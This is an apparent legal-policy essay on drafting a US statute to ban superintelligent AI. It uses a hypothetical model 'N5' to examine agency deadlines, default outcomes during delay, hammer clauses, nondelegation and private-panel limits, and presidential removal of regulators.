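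When an agency fails to make a required decision, somebody can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts compel action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The leading case on unreasonable delay is *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as TRAC. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had spent nearly five years without deciding whether AT&T owed its customers refunds. The court set out six factors. The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason", and a timetable from Congress may supply that rule. Delay is less tolerable when human health is at stake than when only money is. Judges also consider whom the delay hurts and what other work the agency would have to drop, and they can find a delay unreasonable without finding bad faith. In TRAC, the court told the FCC to provide a timetable and kept the case open, but did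 not order a decision.

These factors give an agency a lot of room to delay. In 1993, the advocacy group Public Citizen and a union asked the workplace-safety agency OSHA to tighten its limit on hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer. A federal appeals court found the delay unreasonable in 2002. OSHA issued the new limit in 2006, thirteen years after the request, even though two of the factors, health and the interests of those harmed, had favoured the workers throughout.

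A specific deadline makes a lawsuit over an agency's delay easier to win, as Open Casebook explains, but a court may still refuse to order a decision. The law once required the FDA to decide on generic drug applications within 180 days, and the agency regularly took much longer. When Barr Laboratories sued, a federal appeals court agreed in 1991 that the FDA was breaking the law but refused to order a decision, because moving Barr to the front of the queue would only push other companies back.

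*Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) limits these suits further. Environmentalists argued that the Bureau of Land Management had failed to protect possible wilderness areas from off-road vehicles. The Supreme Court unanimously held that courts can compel only a discrete action that the law requires and can't enforce a broad duty to manage land well. If the statute leaves the content of a decision to the agency, a court can order the agency to decide but can't dictate the decision.

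Sanders and Casar say in their summary that the new agency would "monitor frontier AI systems at all stages of the lifecycle". If a statute required only that, a court would probably treat the duty as too broad to enforce. The duty would be discrete if the statute required the agency to decide, within 60 days of the end of a registered training run, whether the model meets the legal description. The agency could still decide that it does not, but it would have to give reasons, which a court could review.

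Suits over delay also tend to help developers more than the public. Northgate could easily show that it was losing money while an agency delayed a decision on its application. A citizen who fears superintelligence shares that fear with millions of others, and federal courts normally require an injury more particular to the person suing. Congress can't remove that constitutional requirement, even by giving everyone the right to sue.

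### When silence counts as an answer

A statute can avoid the lawsuit by specifying the outcome if the agency misses its deadline. Under a 1996 law, a telephone company can ask the FCC for forbearance, meaning that the FCC stops applying a rule to it. The FCC has a year to deny the request and can extend that by 90 days. If it doesn't deny the request in time, the request is "deemed granted".

Verizon asked in December 2004 for relief from many of the rules on its high-speed data services for businesses. The FCC then had only four members, who split two to two, and the deadline for a decision passed in March 2006. Verizon got the relief without a majority vote or a written decision. When competitors sued, a federal appeals court ruled in *Sprint Nextel v. FCC* (2007) that it had nothing to review, because Congress, not the FCC, had granted the request.

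Companies also learned to withdraw requests that looked likely to fail and try again later. In 2009 the FCC began requiring requests to be complete when filed and restricted late withdrawals.

A "deemed granted" rule would be a bad way to license N5. Northgate would get its license if a tie, a vacancy or an overworked staff prevented a decision before the deadline, and nobody could challenge the result. If Congress wanted such a rule for models that are unlikely to be dangerous, it should at least let a court review the outcome. Congress did this for electricity in 2018, after a tied vote at the federal energy regulator had let disputed power-plant payments in New England take effect without court review.

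Silence can also count as a refusal. When a federal agency fails to answer a claim for an injury within six months, the injured person can treat the claim as denied and sue. A similar rule would keep N5 off while letting Northgate sue.

### Hammer clauses

A hammer clause imposes a predetermined, usually severe outcome if an agency misses its deadline. The R Street Institute (2018) lists these clauses among the common ways Congress constrains agencies. The best-known example is in a 1984 law on hazardous waste.

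By 1984, many members of Congress had stopped trusting the EPA to regulate hazardous waste. The agency had issued its first main waste rules two years late, and in 1982 it briefly lifted a ban on putting drums of liquid waste in landfills. Congress therefore used the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments to ban the land disposal of untreated hazardous waste in stages. The EPA could keep landfills open to a type of waste by specifying how companies had to treat it first. If the EPA didn't specify a treatment, the ban applied.

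The first deadline, in November 1986, covered solvents and dioxins. The second, in July 1987, covered a list of other dangerous wastes that California had already restricted. The EPA had to divide the remaining wastes into three groups, with deadlines in August 1988, June 1989 and May 1990. A "soft hammer" applied to the first two of these three groups. If the EPA missed the deadline, companies could still use a landfill, but it generally needed double liners, and they had to certify that they had no practical alternative. On 8 May 1990, a "hard hammer" would ban land disposal of any listed waste that still had no treatment standard. The EPA could postpone the ban on a particular waste for up to two years if the country lacked the capacity to treat it.

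The EPA issued all five main rules on time. It let the soft hammer apply to many wastes in the first two groups, but dealt with them by the final deadline. Chemical manufacturers would normally have gained from delay, but they needed the rules because without them they would have had nowhere to put their waste.

The same law also set deadlines without a hammer, and it contained at least 44 deadlines in all, according to a court decision that Mastrodimos cites. That case concerned waste storage tank rules due in March 1985. The White House budget office held them up, and environmentalists had to get a court order in 1986. This is one comparison within one statute, but it suggests that the hammer changed the agency's priorities.

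It didn't guarantee good rules. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the part of the May 1990 rule that let companies dilute some wastes instead of treating them properly.

Section 112(j) of the Clean Air Act, added in 1990, is a weaker hammer provision. Congress told the EPA to set limits on toxic air pollution for each category of large industrial plant, finishing by November 2000. If the agency was 18 months late for a category, every plant in it had to apply for an individual permit, and the permitting authority, usually a state agency, had to work out the limit the EPA should have set.

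In spring 2002 the EPA still owed standards for dozens of categories. Shortly before the automatic consequence for missing its deadline was due to take effect, the agency changed the procedure so that plants could file a short notice in May and a full application two years later. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued, and the EPA agreed to a faster timetable. It finished most of the standards by early 2004. The EPA could weaken the consequence because it controlled the application process, so drafters should write the outcome into the statute and make sure it doesn't depend on a procedure the agency can postpone.

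A hammer clause can also put a temporary rule in place when an agency misses its deadline. Congress gave the FDA until November 1992 to finish its rules on nutrition labels and said that the proposed rules would otherwise become final. The FDA missed the deadline, the proposed rules became law, and the agency replaced them within two months. A similar clause would work well for AI testing standards, because an imperfect standard is usually better than none.

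For a decision about one model, the hammer could be a halt. If the agency hadn't decided within 60 days of a positive test, N5 would have to stop until the agency decided. Congress might find it harder to carry out a threat to halt the whole industry. The 1984 law let factories keep operating once they had treated their waste, but an automatic halt to all frontier AI would put so much money at risk that developers could reasonably expect Congress to postpone it.

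### What deadlines do to the quality of decisions

*Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) uses the federal government's regular listings of planned rules to compare rulemakings with and without deadlines. Agencies with deadlines were somewhat faster, but also more likely to skip public comment before a rule took effect. This is a correlation, and Congress may set deadlines for subjects that would be urgent anyway. An agency that skipped comment to save three months when deciding whether an AI system is superintelligent might lose much more time defending its decision in court.

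Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA in return for target dates for its reviews, although no law compelled the agency to meet them. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effects of the FDA's review deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. Using data on new drugs approved between 1950 and 2005, they found that after the deadlines were introduced, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. Compared with drugs approved at other times, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by the manufacturer for safety reasons (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's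 most serious warning (1.2 to 20.5).

The intervals are wide because few drugs have such problems. FDA staff also disputed the data and reported that the agency's own records showed no significant association. Carpenter and his colleagues made corrections and still found one, and a 2012 study by Carpenter and different co-authors supported their finding. Difficult drugs may simply take longer to review, which would put more of them near the deadline even if nobody rushed. The evidence that deadlines caused unsafe approvals is therefore only suggestive, but it is strong enough that a drafter should plan for the possibility.

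Slower reviews hurt patients too. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs under the fee programme had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper estimate of the loss from unsafe drugs was 56,000 years. The balance of benefit and harm could be very different for superintelligence, because a mistaken approval might cause harm that withdrawing the approval later could not limit.

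An FDA reviewer who runs out of time can meet the target without approving the drug by sending a letter that lists the remaining problems. An AI agency should have the same option. If its staff have tested N5 in only thirty of the fifty fields by day 60, they should be able to refuse approval for now and name the missing tests. Otherwise the deadline would push them towards whichever answer causes less trouble at the time.

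### Three defaults for an AI determination

A statute should specify whether N5 runs while the agency has not decided.

| If nobody decides | Who gains from delay | How someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Development continues | The developer, and officials who want to avoid a fight | The developer sends documents late, or in huge quantities, and keeps changing the model |
| Development stops | Competitors, and opponents of AI | Politicians leave posts empty, or officials demand unrelated concessions before they will decide |
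| Development stops for a fixed time unless someone renews the halt | The developer, as the end date approaches; the agency, if renewal is easy | The developer withholds evidence until the halt expires, or the agency keeps renewing it on the same evidence |

The first default makes sense when a model is very unlikely to be superintelligent, for example because it has passed a good test. An agency with a hundred such models awaiting a decision should not keep them all switched off.

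Stopping development gives Northgate a reason to cooperate, since every missing document keeps N5 off for longer. But it also gives the agency a lot of leverage. An official could hint that the application would be decided sooner if Northgate moved a data centre to a particular state, and the company might agree without going to court. A halt is also less useful if foreign developers carry on. Some in the technology industry have raised this objection to a mandatory American pause, according to Roll Call.

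A temporary stop suits a model that has failed one test when officials are still unsure about it. Temporary drug scheduling works the same way. During the 30-day hold described earlier, the time horizon METR measures would grow by only about a fifth.

The hold's time limit needs rules to stop either side from abusing it. If Northgate delivers its training logs on day 29, the agency has no time to read them, so the clock should stop while the company owes documents. But then an official could keep the clock stopped by requesting more documents. American merger review has this problem. Its first waiting period is also 30 days, but a request for more documents extends it until 30 days after the companies have substantially complied, and complying often takes many months. The AI agency should therefore have to send one list of documents at the start, and a judge should settle any dispute over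 the list within days.

Renewal should require new evidence or a court's approval, since an agency that could renew the hold twelve times on its own could keep N5 off for a year without proving anything. The statute must also cover a late ruling by the judge. It could extend the hold once, for perhaps 14 days, if the agency applied for confirmation on time. Federal courts already work at this speed. A restraining order issued without hearing the other side normally lasts no more than 14 days, and a judge can usually extend it only once.

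LegisLetter reports that the Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme would also end by default after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If Congress were too divided to renew it, compulsory testing would stop without a vote to end it, at a time when models would presumably be far more capable than they are now.

### The Sanders–Casar pause

The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would apply the second default to all advanced AI. According to Stan, it would last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary instead requires an agency that is "up and running" with clear rules and review processes, but sets no deadline for meeting that condition.

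The two versions could produce pauses of very different lengths. Large agencies almost always have vacancies, so a strict reading of "fully staffed" might never be satisfied, while an agency could be "up and running" with fifty people in temporary office space.

Supporters of a longer pause could exploit the strict version by keeping posts empty. Senators could refuse to confirm a secretary, for example, much as they did with the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. After Congress created the bureau in July 2010, 44 Republican senators vowed to block any director until Congress changed the bureau's structure, and the Senate did not confirm one until July 2013. President Obama filled the post in the meantime with an appointment that bypassed the Senate, but a later Supreme Court decision made that much harder to repeat.

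An administration that opposed the pause could instead use the rules to end it. President Trump has repeatedly described AI as a race that the United States must win. His officials could hire a small staff, publish ten pages of permissive rules and declare the pause over. Opponents would have to persuade a court that the rules weren't "clear".

The pause does have the main advantage of a hammer clause. Developers could not train their next large models until the department finished its work, so they would have a strong reason to lobby for its budget and help it write usable rules. However, they would have an even stronger reason to lobby Congress to repeal the pause.

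Sanders's data-centre bill of March 2026 would be harder to escape. Its moratorium would last until Congress passed AI legislation that "expressly terminates the moratorium", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. No agency could end it by issuing weak rules. But 41 senators could prolong it by blocking a vote, even if most of Congress thought the new safeguards were adequate.

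A fixed limit with temporary rules would be better than either version. The pause could last 12 months. If the department hadn't issued rules by then, temporary rules written into the statute would take effect, as the proposed nutrition labels did. These temporary rules could require registration of large training runs, tests before internal use and an automatic 30-day hold after a positive result. The permanent ban on superintelligence would continue throughout, and neither side would gain much by keeping the department unstaffed.

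The bill should also specify what happens if a court later strikes down the department's rules. When a court threw out the EPA's standards for industrial boilers in 2007, states and companies were unsure whether section 112(j) applied to those boilers again. An AI developer halfway through a training run would need to know on the day of the ruling whether the pause applied again.

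## Constitutional limits on handing over the decision

A court can also throw out an agency's rules by finding that the agency never had the power to write them. The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, so Northgate could argue that Congress gives some of that power away when it lets an official decide what counts as superintelligence. This argument almost never wins. Companies do better when they argue that Congress never clearly gave the agency the power it used.

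### The intelligible-principle test

The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving away its legislative power. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has asked whether Congress gave officials an "intelligible principle" to follow. The test is very lenient. A Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, counts only two statutes that the Court has struck down on this ground, both in 1935.

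The Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025) shows how much Congress may leave to an agency. Telephone carriers must pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries, and the FCC sets the rate every quarter. The rate rose from under 4% of the carriers' interstate and international revenue in 1998 to nearly 37% in 2025. The challengers argued that Congress should have set a numerical limit, but the Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority, in enough detail for courts and the public to tell whether the agency has followed the law. The statute met this test because the FCC could raise only a "sufficient" amount, and could spend it only on services that were essential, affordable and already in most homes.

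Under the opinion, Congress doesn't have to write 10^26 or any other number into a ban on superintelligence, because a description in words can restrain an agency just as well. Such a description can also let the details change over time. The telephone statute describes universal service as "an evolving level" of service, and Kagan thought this was nearly inevitable because a programme that guaranteed only a landline in every home would have become obsolete.

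But Kagan also repeated that an agency needs more guidance when its decisions "affect the entire national economy" than when it settles a narrow technical point, such as what counts as a country grain elevator. Halting the most capable AI systems is much closer to a decision about the national economy, so a statute that banned "any system the Secretary considers superintelligent" could be struck down. The definition in Sanders and Casar's summary, which covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, would probably be upheld because it at least gives officials something to measure.

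The delegation would be less likely to survive a court challenge if Congress gave the decision to an independent agency, whose heads the president can't freely dismiss. Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined Kagan's opinion but warned that broad delegations to such agencies raise serious constitutional problems. He and the three dissenters might therefore vote against such a delegation. Kavanaugh suggested that independent agencies might have to submit their rules to Congress for approval. S. 2938 already requires congressional approval before the Energy Secretary can redefine which systems it covers.

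### Major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political importance must point to clear permission from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the EPA's authority to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants did not let it shift the country's electricity generation away from coal.

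The major questions doctrine came up again in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs on most of the world under a 1977 emergency law that lets the president "regulate" imports. The Court ruled against him six to three in February, but only Chief Justice John Roberts and two colleagues relied on the doctrine. Kagan and two others thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous". That may be too strong, because the main dissent argued for an exception in foreign affairs and did not reject the doctrine. Six justices might still apply it in a purely domestic case.

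This doctrine poses little risk to a new statute that plainly authorises an official to halt superintelligent systems. The risk is much greater when an agency tries to do the same under an older law, for example if the Commerce Department stopped N5 under its export rules, as it did Fable 5. Roberts rejected any exception for emergencies. He was more guarded on foreign affairs, stressing that the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone. A court might therefore read export-control powers more generously than the tariff claim, although an order that switched off an American company's model for American users would be hard to describe as a control on exports.

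Roberts also said that Congress normally delegates its tariff powers by naming the power, limiting it (one law caps the tariff at 15% and its duration at 150 days), and often requiring an investigation first. An AI statute could do the same by listing the orders an official may give. If it allowed her only to halt "systems", and she closed data centres or stopped chip production, she might lose in court even though Congress had clearly wanted superintelligence banned.

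### Who decides what "most" means

Under a precedent called *Chevron*, federal courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

This matters a great deal for a phrase like "most cognitive work". N5 beats professionals in forty-one of fifty fields, so the agency would say it qualifies. But if the nine fields it loses account for 55% of the hours people spend on cognitive work, a judge who thought "most" referred to hours would rule that N5 does not qualify, even while accepting every test result. The lenient review described earlier would still apply to the agency's factual findings, but not to its reading of "most".

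Congress can avoid this by expressly giving the agency the power to define the term. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, the Supreme Court recognised in *Loper Bright* that some statutes "expressly delegate" to an agency the authority to give meaning to a term, while others use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". If the statute told the Secretary to define "most cognitive work" by rule, a judge would ask whether her definition was within Congress's limits and whether she had explained it properly. She could define it by fields or hours, provided she did so before N5's results came in.

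Delegating this explicitly carries a risk. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, suggests that the Court kept the lenient intelligible-principle test because the end of *Chevron* and the rise of the major questions doctrine had already addressed its worries about delegation. An express grant largely avoids both safeguards, so judges who dislike the result would have only the nondelegation doctrine left and might apply it more strictly.

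### Can an agency's finding define a crime?

Agents found Daniel and Lyrissa Touby making a stimulant called Euphoria in a drug laboratory in their home. Congress had never banned Euphoria by name, but the Drug Enforcement Administration had banned it temporarily under a law that lets the Attorney General act against a new drug to avoid an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Toubys objected that the government's chief prosecutor had in effect written the criminal law they were accused of breaking.

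The Supreme Court unanimously rejected their argument in *Touby v. United States* (1991). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor left open whether Congress must give more specific guidance when an agency's decision can send people to prison, because this law was specific enough either way. It restricted the Attorney General in several ways, including by requiring him to consider certain facts before acting. Thurgood Marshall, joined by Harry Blackmun, added that he thought the result depended on a defendant's right to challenge the ban at trial.

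An AI law could work similarly. The Secretary would publish an order naming N5, and anyone who kept running it would commit a crime. But the Toubys made Euphoria while the ban was in force, and Northgate would have finished N5 before anyone decided it was superintelligent. The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment, so Northgate could be punished under the order only for what it did afterwards, such as copying the weights or refusing to shut the model down.

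To punish Northgate for building N5, prosecutors would have to rely on the statute's own definition. A criminal law is void if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and a ban on any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence would be easy to challenge on that ground.

A model is also harder to identify than a drug. Chemists can test whether a powder is Euphoria, but if Northgate trained N5 for another week and called the result N6, its lawyers would say the order no longer applied. The order should therefore cover any system built from N5's weights.

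Some justices have become more sceptical of such delegations since *Touby*. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Court narrowly upheld a law that let the Attorney General decide whether people convicted before its passage had to register as sex offenders. Those who failed to register when required faced prison. Justice Neil Gorsuch objected in dissent to letting the nation's chief prosecutor write his own criminal code. According to the Harvard comment, four justices, including Roberts, showed interest in a stricter doctrine. Roberts joined Kagan's opinion on telephone charges six years later, but he could still think that delegations require a stricter rule when prison is at stake.

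### Can a panel give the binding answer?

If the nine specialists who assess N5 are private citizens, Congress can't simply make their verdict law. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the larger coal producers and their miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the people setting the rules might have interests opposed to those of the people bound by them. Northgate could raise the same objection to a panellist who works for a competitor.

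Private experts may still give advice. After *Carter Coal*, Congress let boards of coal producers propose prices that a government agency could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this arrangement in 1940 and followed the same approach in *Consumers' Research*. A private company prepares the forecasts behind the telephone charge, and the challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamps them. Kagan answered that the forecasts have no effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". An official could therefore adopt all of a panel's findings, so long as she was free to reject them. If the statute required her to sign whenever the panel found a system superintelligent, the panel would be making the decision, and her signature would probably not be enough.

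Lower courts disagree about how much control the government must keep over a private body to which it delegates power. Congress gave a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power to propose and enforce rules for thoroughbred racing under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found the enforcement powers unconstitutional. The authority can investigate, fine and sue people without asking the FTC first, and its penalties take effect immediately unless a judge or the FTC suspends them. The Sixth Circuit upheld the same law in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025), reasoning that the FTC can overturn a penalty and could write rules to tighten its control. Requests for Supreme Court review of both decisions were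 pending in September 2026. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson has doubted whether a separate rule against private delegation exists.

The Fifth Circuit would very likely strike down the automatic 30-day hold suggested earlier if a private panel's finding triggered it.

Congress could instead bring the panel into the government. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts can treat a body as part of the government even if the statute calls it "private". They also look at whether the government created it, gave it public aims and appoints most of its leaders. Members with lasting posts and significant legal authority would then be federal officers, and the Constitution restricts who may appoint them.

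In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court considered the Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of sixteen volunteer experts who recommend medical services that most insurers must then cover free of charge. The Court held that the health secretary could appoint them without Senate confirmation because he can dismiss them and block their recommendations before they take effect.

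An AI panel could follow this model. Its finding would start the hold after 48 hours unless the Secretary blocked it in writing. She could still protect Northgate, but only by signing the decision herself. If Congress wanted a finding that no official could block, the president would probably have to nominate the panellists and the Senate confirm them. Appointing them this way might take longer than testing N5.

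### The stricter European rule

EU law limits how much discretion an agency may hold, even when the legislature has given it clear guidance. The rule comes from *Meroni* (1958), in which a steel company challenged charges that two private-law bodies had calculated for a scrap-metal scheme. The Court of Justice held that the authority in charge of the scheme could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, subject to strict review, and not wide discretion to make policy.

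In 2014 the court applied the rule to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency that can restrict short selling, which means betting that a price will fall. ESMA can act only if there is a threat to the orderly working of markets or to financial stability, and national authorities have failed to deal with it or been unable to (Stanley, *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets*). Its restrictions lapse after three months unless it renews them. Britain argued that this still left ESMA too much discretion. The court answered that the powers were "precisely delineated and amenable to judicial review" (quoted in Repasi 2014, *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice*).

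Britain had reason to hope for a different result, because the court's adviser had recommended annulling the power four months earlier, though on another ground. According to the Court of Justice's press release on the *Advocate General's Opinion* (2013), he thought the power went beyond what the EU could adopt as a measure to harmonise the internal market.

*Meroni* poses little problem for the EU's AI Act, because the European Commission makes the designations itself and the scientific panel only alerts it. A separate European AI agency would be more constrained. It could probably impose a temporary halt on N5 if the law listed the conditions as carefully as ESMA's rules do. It probably could not decide how much risk from superintelligence Europeans should accept, or lift a permanent ban because it judged the technology safe. The EU already avoids this problem for medicines by having an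 agency assess the drug and the Commission formally approve it.

### A clause that would probably survive

An American statute could combine these lessons in five provisions:

1. **Purpose.** The Act exists to stop anyone from training or running an AI system that could escape human control because it outperforms people at most cognitive work.
2. **Factors.** Before halting a system, the Secretary must make findings on the share of tasks in a published list of occupations at which it beats experienced professionals, how long it can work without help, and whether it can get around its safeguards. She must also find at least a one-in-twenty chance that it meets the statutory description.
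3. **Authority.** The Secretary shall define "most cognitive work" by rule, and may order named companies to stop training, running, copying or transferring a system and anything they build from it.
4. **Adoption.** An expert panel reports its finding and its reasons. The finding has no legal effect until the Secretary adopts it, with or without changes, in a signed order.
5. **Review.** The developer may challenge the order in court immediately, and anyone accused of disobeying it may challenge it again at trial.

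The second provision uses "must make findings" to avoid a dispute that arose in *Consumers' Research*. Under the telephone statute, the FCC "shall consider" certain criteria, and the justices disagreed about whether a service had to meet every one. Gorsuch thought the FCC could trade the criteria off against each other, which made the agency's power look much wider.

The grant of authority and the adoption step would probably survive a constitutional challenge if the Secretary is an ordinary cabinet member. The 48-hour version of the hold is less certain to survive, even with a government panel. The health secretary has far more time to step in under the insurance coverage rules at issue in *Braidwood*, because insurers have at least a year before a new recommendation binds them. In Europe, the Commission would have to take the Secretary's place.

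The criminal penalty is the most doubtful part. *Touby* did not settle how specific Congress must be when violators can be imprisoned, and the clause would send people to prison for defying an order that might rest on a 5% probability. The government could reply that it is punishing disobedience, as courts do when someone ignores an injunction that later turns out to be mistaken. Congress could reduce the risk by limiting the penalty for breaking a temporary hold to heavy fines and reserving prison for people who defy an order that a court has confirmed.

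## Protecting the decision-makers from dismissal

The clause above leaves the decision on N5 to a cabinet secretary, whom the president can dismiss for any reason. Congress has often tried to prevent such dismissals through removal protection, a rule that an official may be dismissed only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down that protection for one agency, and its reasoning covers most others. Anyone drafting an AI law now needs other ways to protect a finding from presidential pressure.

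### For and against protection

Suppose the nine specialists are about to report a 60% chance that N5 is superintelligent. Northgate could lose billions, and the president, who has promised to win the AI race, could replace five of the nine before they sign. He may not need to, because a specialist who fears losing her post may lower her estimate.

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) describes this problem at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. President Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an accusation of mortgage fraud. The Court reasoned that if any alleged misstep could justify removal, governors would have that in mind whenever they spoke or voted.

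But halting N5 would be among the largest decisions a government can make, and voters can't dismiss a scientist with a fixed term. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which the Supreme Court decided on the same day, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that when officials use power badly, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Protected officials also still face political pressure. Roberts quoted a 2001 article in which Elena Kagan, who dissented in the case, wrote that insulating an agency from the president tends to strengthen Congress's power over it. A senator with Northgate's data centres in his state could pressure a panel as hard as any president.

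Protection from dismissal is easier to justify for the people who test N5 than for the official who decides whether to stop it. The public gains nothing when a president fires someone over an accurate measurement, but it can reasonably expect an elected leader to answer for a decision to halt the system.

### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Slaughter*

In 1926 the Supreme Court held that a president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent. It made a large exception in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). President Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without citing any of the causes listed in the statute. Humphrey died soon afterward, and his estate won his back pay. The Court reasoned that the FTC's work resembled a legislature's or a court's, so Congress could limit the president's power to remove its members. Congress went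 on to create dozens of similar commissions.

The Court began to narrow the exception in earnest in cases about agencies with a single head. *Seila Law* (2020) ended removal protection for the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and *Collins* (2021) did the same for the director of the agency that oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. As Ballotpedia notes, neither decision fully overturned *Humphrey's*.

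In *Collins*, the shareholders who sued could not undo the agency's actions just because its director was unconstitutionally protected from dismissal. They had to show that the protection had harmed them. If Congress unconstitutionally protected an AI administrator, Northgate would similarly have to show, to escape an order, that N5 would have stayed on under an administrator the president could fire.

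In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Slaughter*, the Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's*. Roberts reasoned that the FTC's powers to write binding rules, decide cases against companies in-house, and sue in federal court are all executive, and so are the president's to control. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in dissent that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that the founders' views were far from settled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

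### What Congress can still do

A five-member AI commission that could license or halt N5 would have the same kinds of power as the FTC, so the president could fire any of its members at will. Since *Seila Law*, the president has also been able to fire a single administrator at will.

An expert panel has a better chance of being protected from dismissal, provided that it only investigates and reports. Roberts contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which earlier justices had treated as an aid to Congress. He did not decide whether Congress may protect officials who hold only such powers, but a panel that tested N5 and published a probability could make a respectable case for protection. That case would fail if the panel's finding automatically started a halt, even for 30 days. Congress probably can't both protect panellists from dismissal by the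 president and give their findings legal effect.

Placing the panel in the legislative branch, beside the Government Accountability Office, would strengthen the case. The president can't fire the head of that office, who audits the executive branch and serves a 15-year term. But a panel there could not enforce its demands for access to N5. An executive department would have to do that, and a hostile president could tell it not to.

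The law is less certain for the engineers who run the tests. The law firm Jones Day (2026) points out that *Slaughter* did not directly address civil servants or "inferior officers" (officials who work under an agency's leaders), but that it can be used to argue for presidential control over them too.

Drafters should also plan for the possibility that a court will find the removal protection unconstitutional. Judges who do so usually strike only that provision and leave the agency's powers in place. Congress might therefore give a commission enormous authority because the president would not control it, and a court ruling could then give him that control. Justice Neil Gorsuch asked in his *Slaughter* concurrence whether Congress would have delegated so much had it foreseen this. To take the power back, Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto.

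An AI statute could provide that, if a court strikes down the commissioners' protection from dismissal, they keep the power to halt systems but lose the power to approve new ones until Congress votes again. That would suit a ban on superintelligence, though a president could still use halts against companies he disliked.

### The Federal Reserve exception

The Court kept Cook in office by five votes to four while her case continues, and held that Congress may protect the Federal Reserve's governors from dismissal. The majority reasoned that the Federal Reserve continues a tradition of keeping monetary policy away from politicians. In 1791 the First Congress chartered a national bank whose directors answered to private shareholders, and when Congress created a second bank in 1816, the president appointed only five of its 25 directors.

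An AI agency could argue that it needs the same independence. Alexander Hamilton wanted the first bank to resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies", and a president eager to beat China to superintelligence faces a similar temptation. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the justices may look for a precedent from the founding era, and the Federal Reserve is so far the only exception.

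The founders' nearest equivalent to an AI agency does not support protecting decision-makers from dismissal. In 1790 Congress let three officials judge whether inventions deserved patents, and all three were members of the president's cabinet. An 1838 law, passed after a series of deadly steamboat boiler explosions, is closer in substance. It had federal judges appoint inspectors to examine the boilers, but it came half a century too late to count as founding-era practice.

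The exception is also poorly defined. Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed officials* (2025) reports that Kagan called the Court's 2025 order invoking it a "puzzle", because she thought the central bank's independence rested on the same foundations as that of other agencies. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between *Cook* and *Slaughter*. A later Court could widen the exception or abandon it, so Congress would be unwise to build an AI agency on it. Copying the Federal Reserve's structure would be even worse, because commercial banks own its regional banks, and the equivalent AI regulator would be partly owned by Northgate.

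### A nuclear commissioner's dismissal

By law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five members serve staggered five-year terms, and the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 President Trump ignored this protection and fired Christopher Hanson, a Democrat whose term ran to 2029. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, he was the first commissioner fired by a president since the commission was created in 1975.

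The e-mail dismissing Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave no cause. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations do better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction" (Michigan Public, *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). Republicans later defended the dismissal by alleging that approvals of new reactors had been too slow (E&E News, *NRC nominee vows to promote safety, independence*). The president wanted those reactors partly to power AI.

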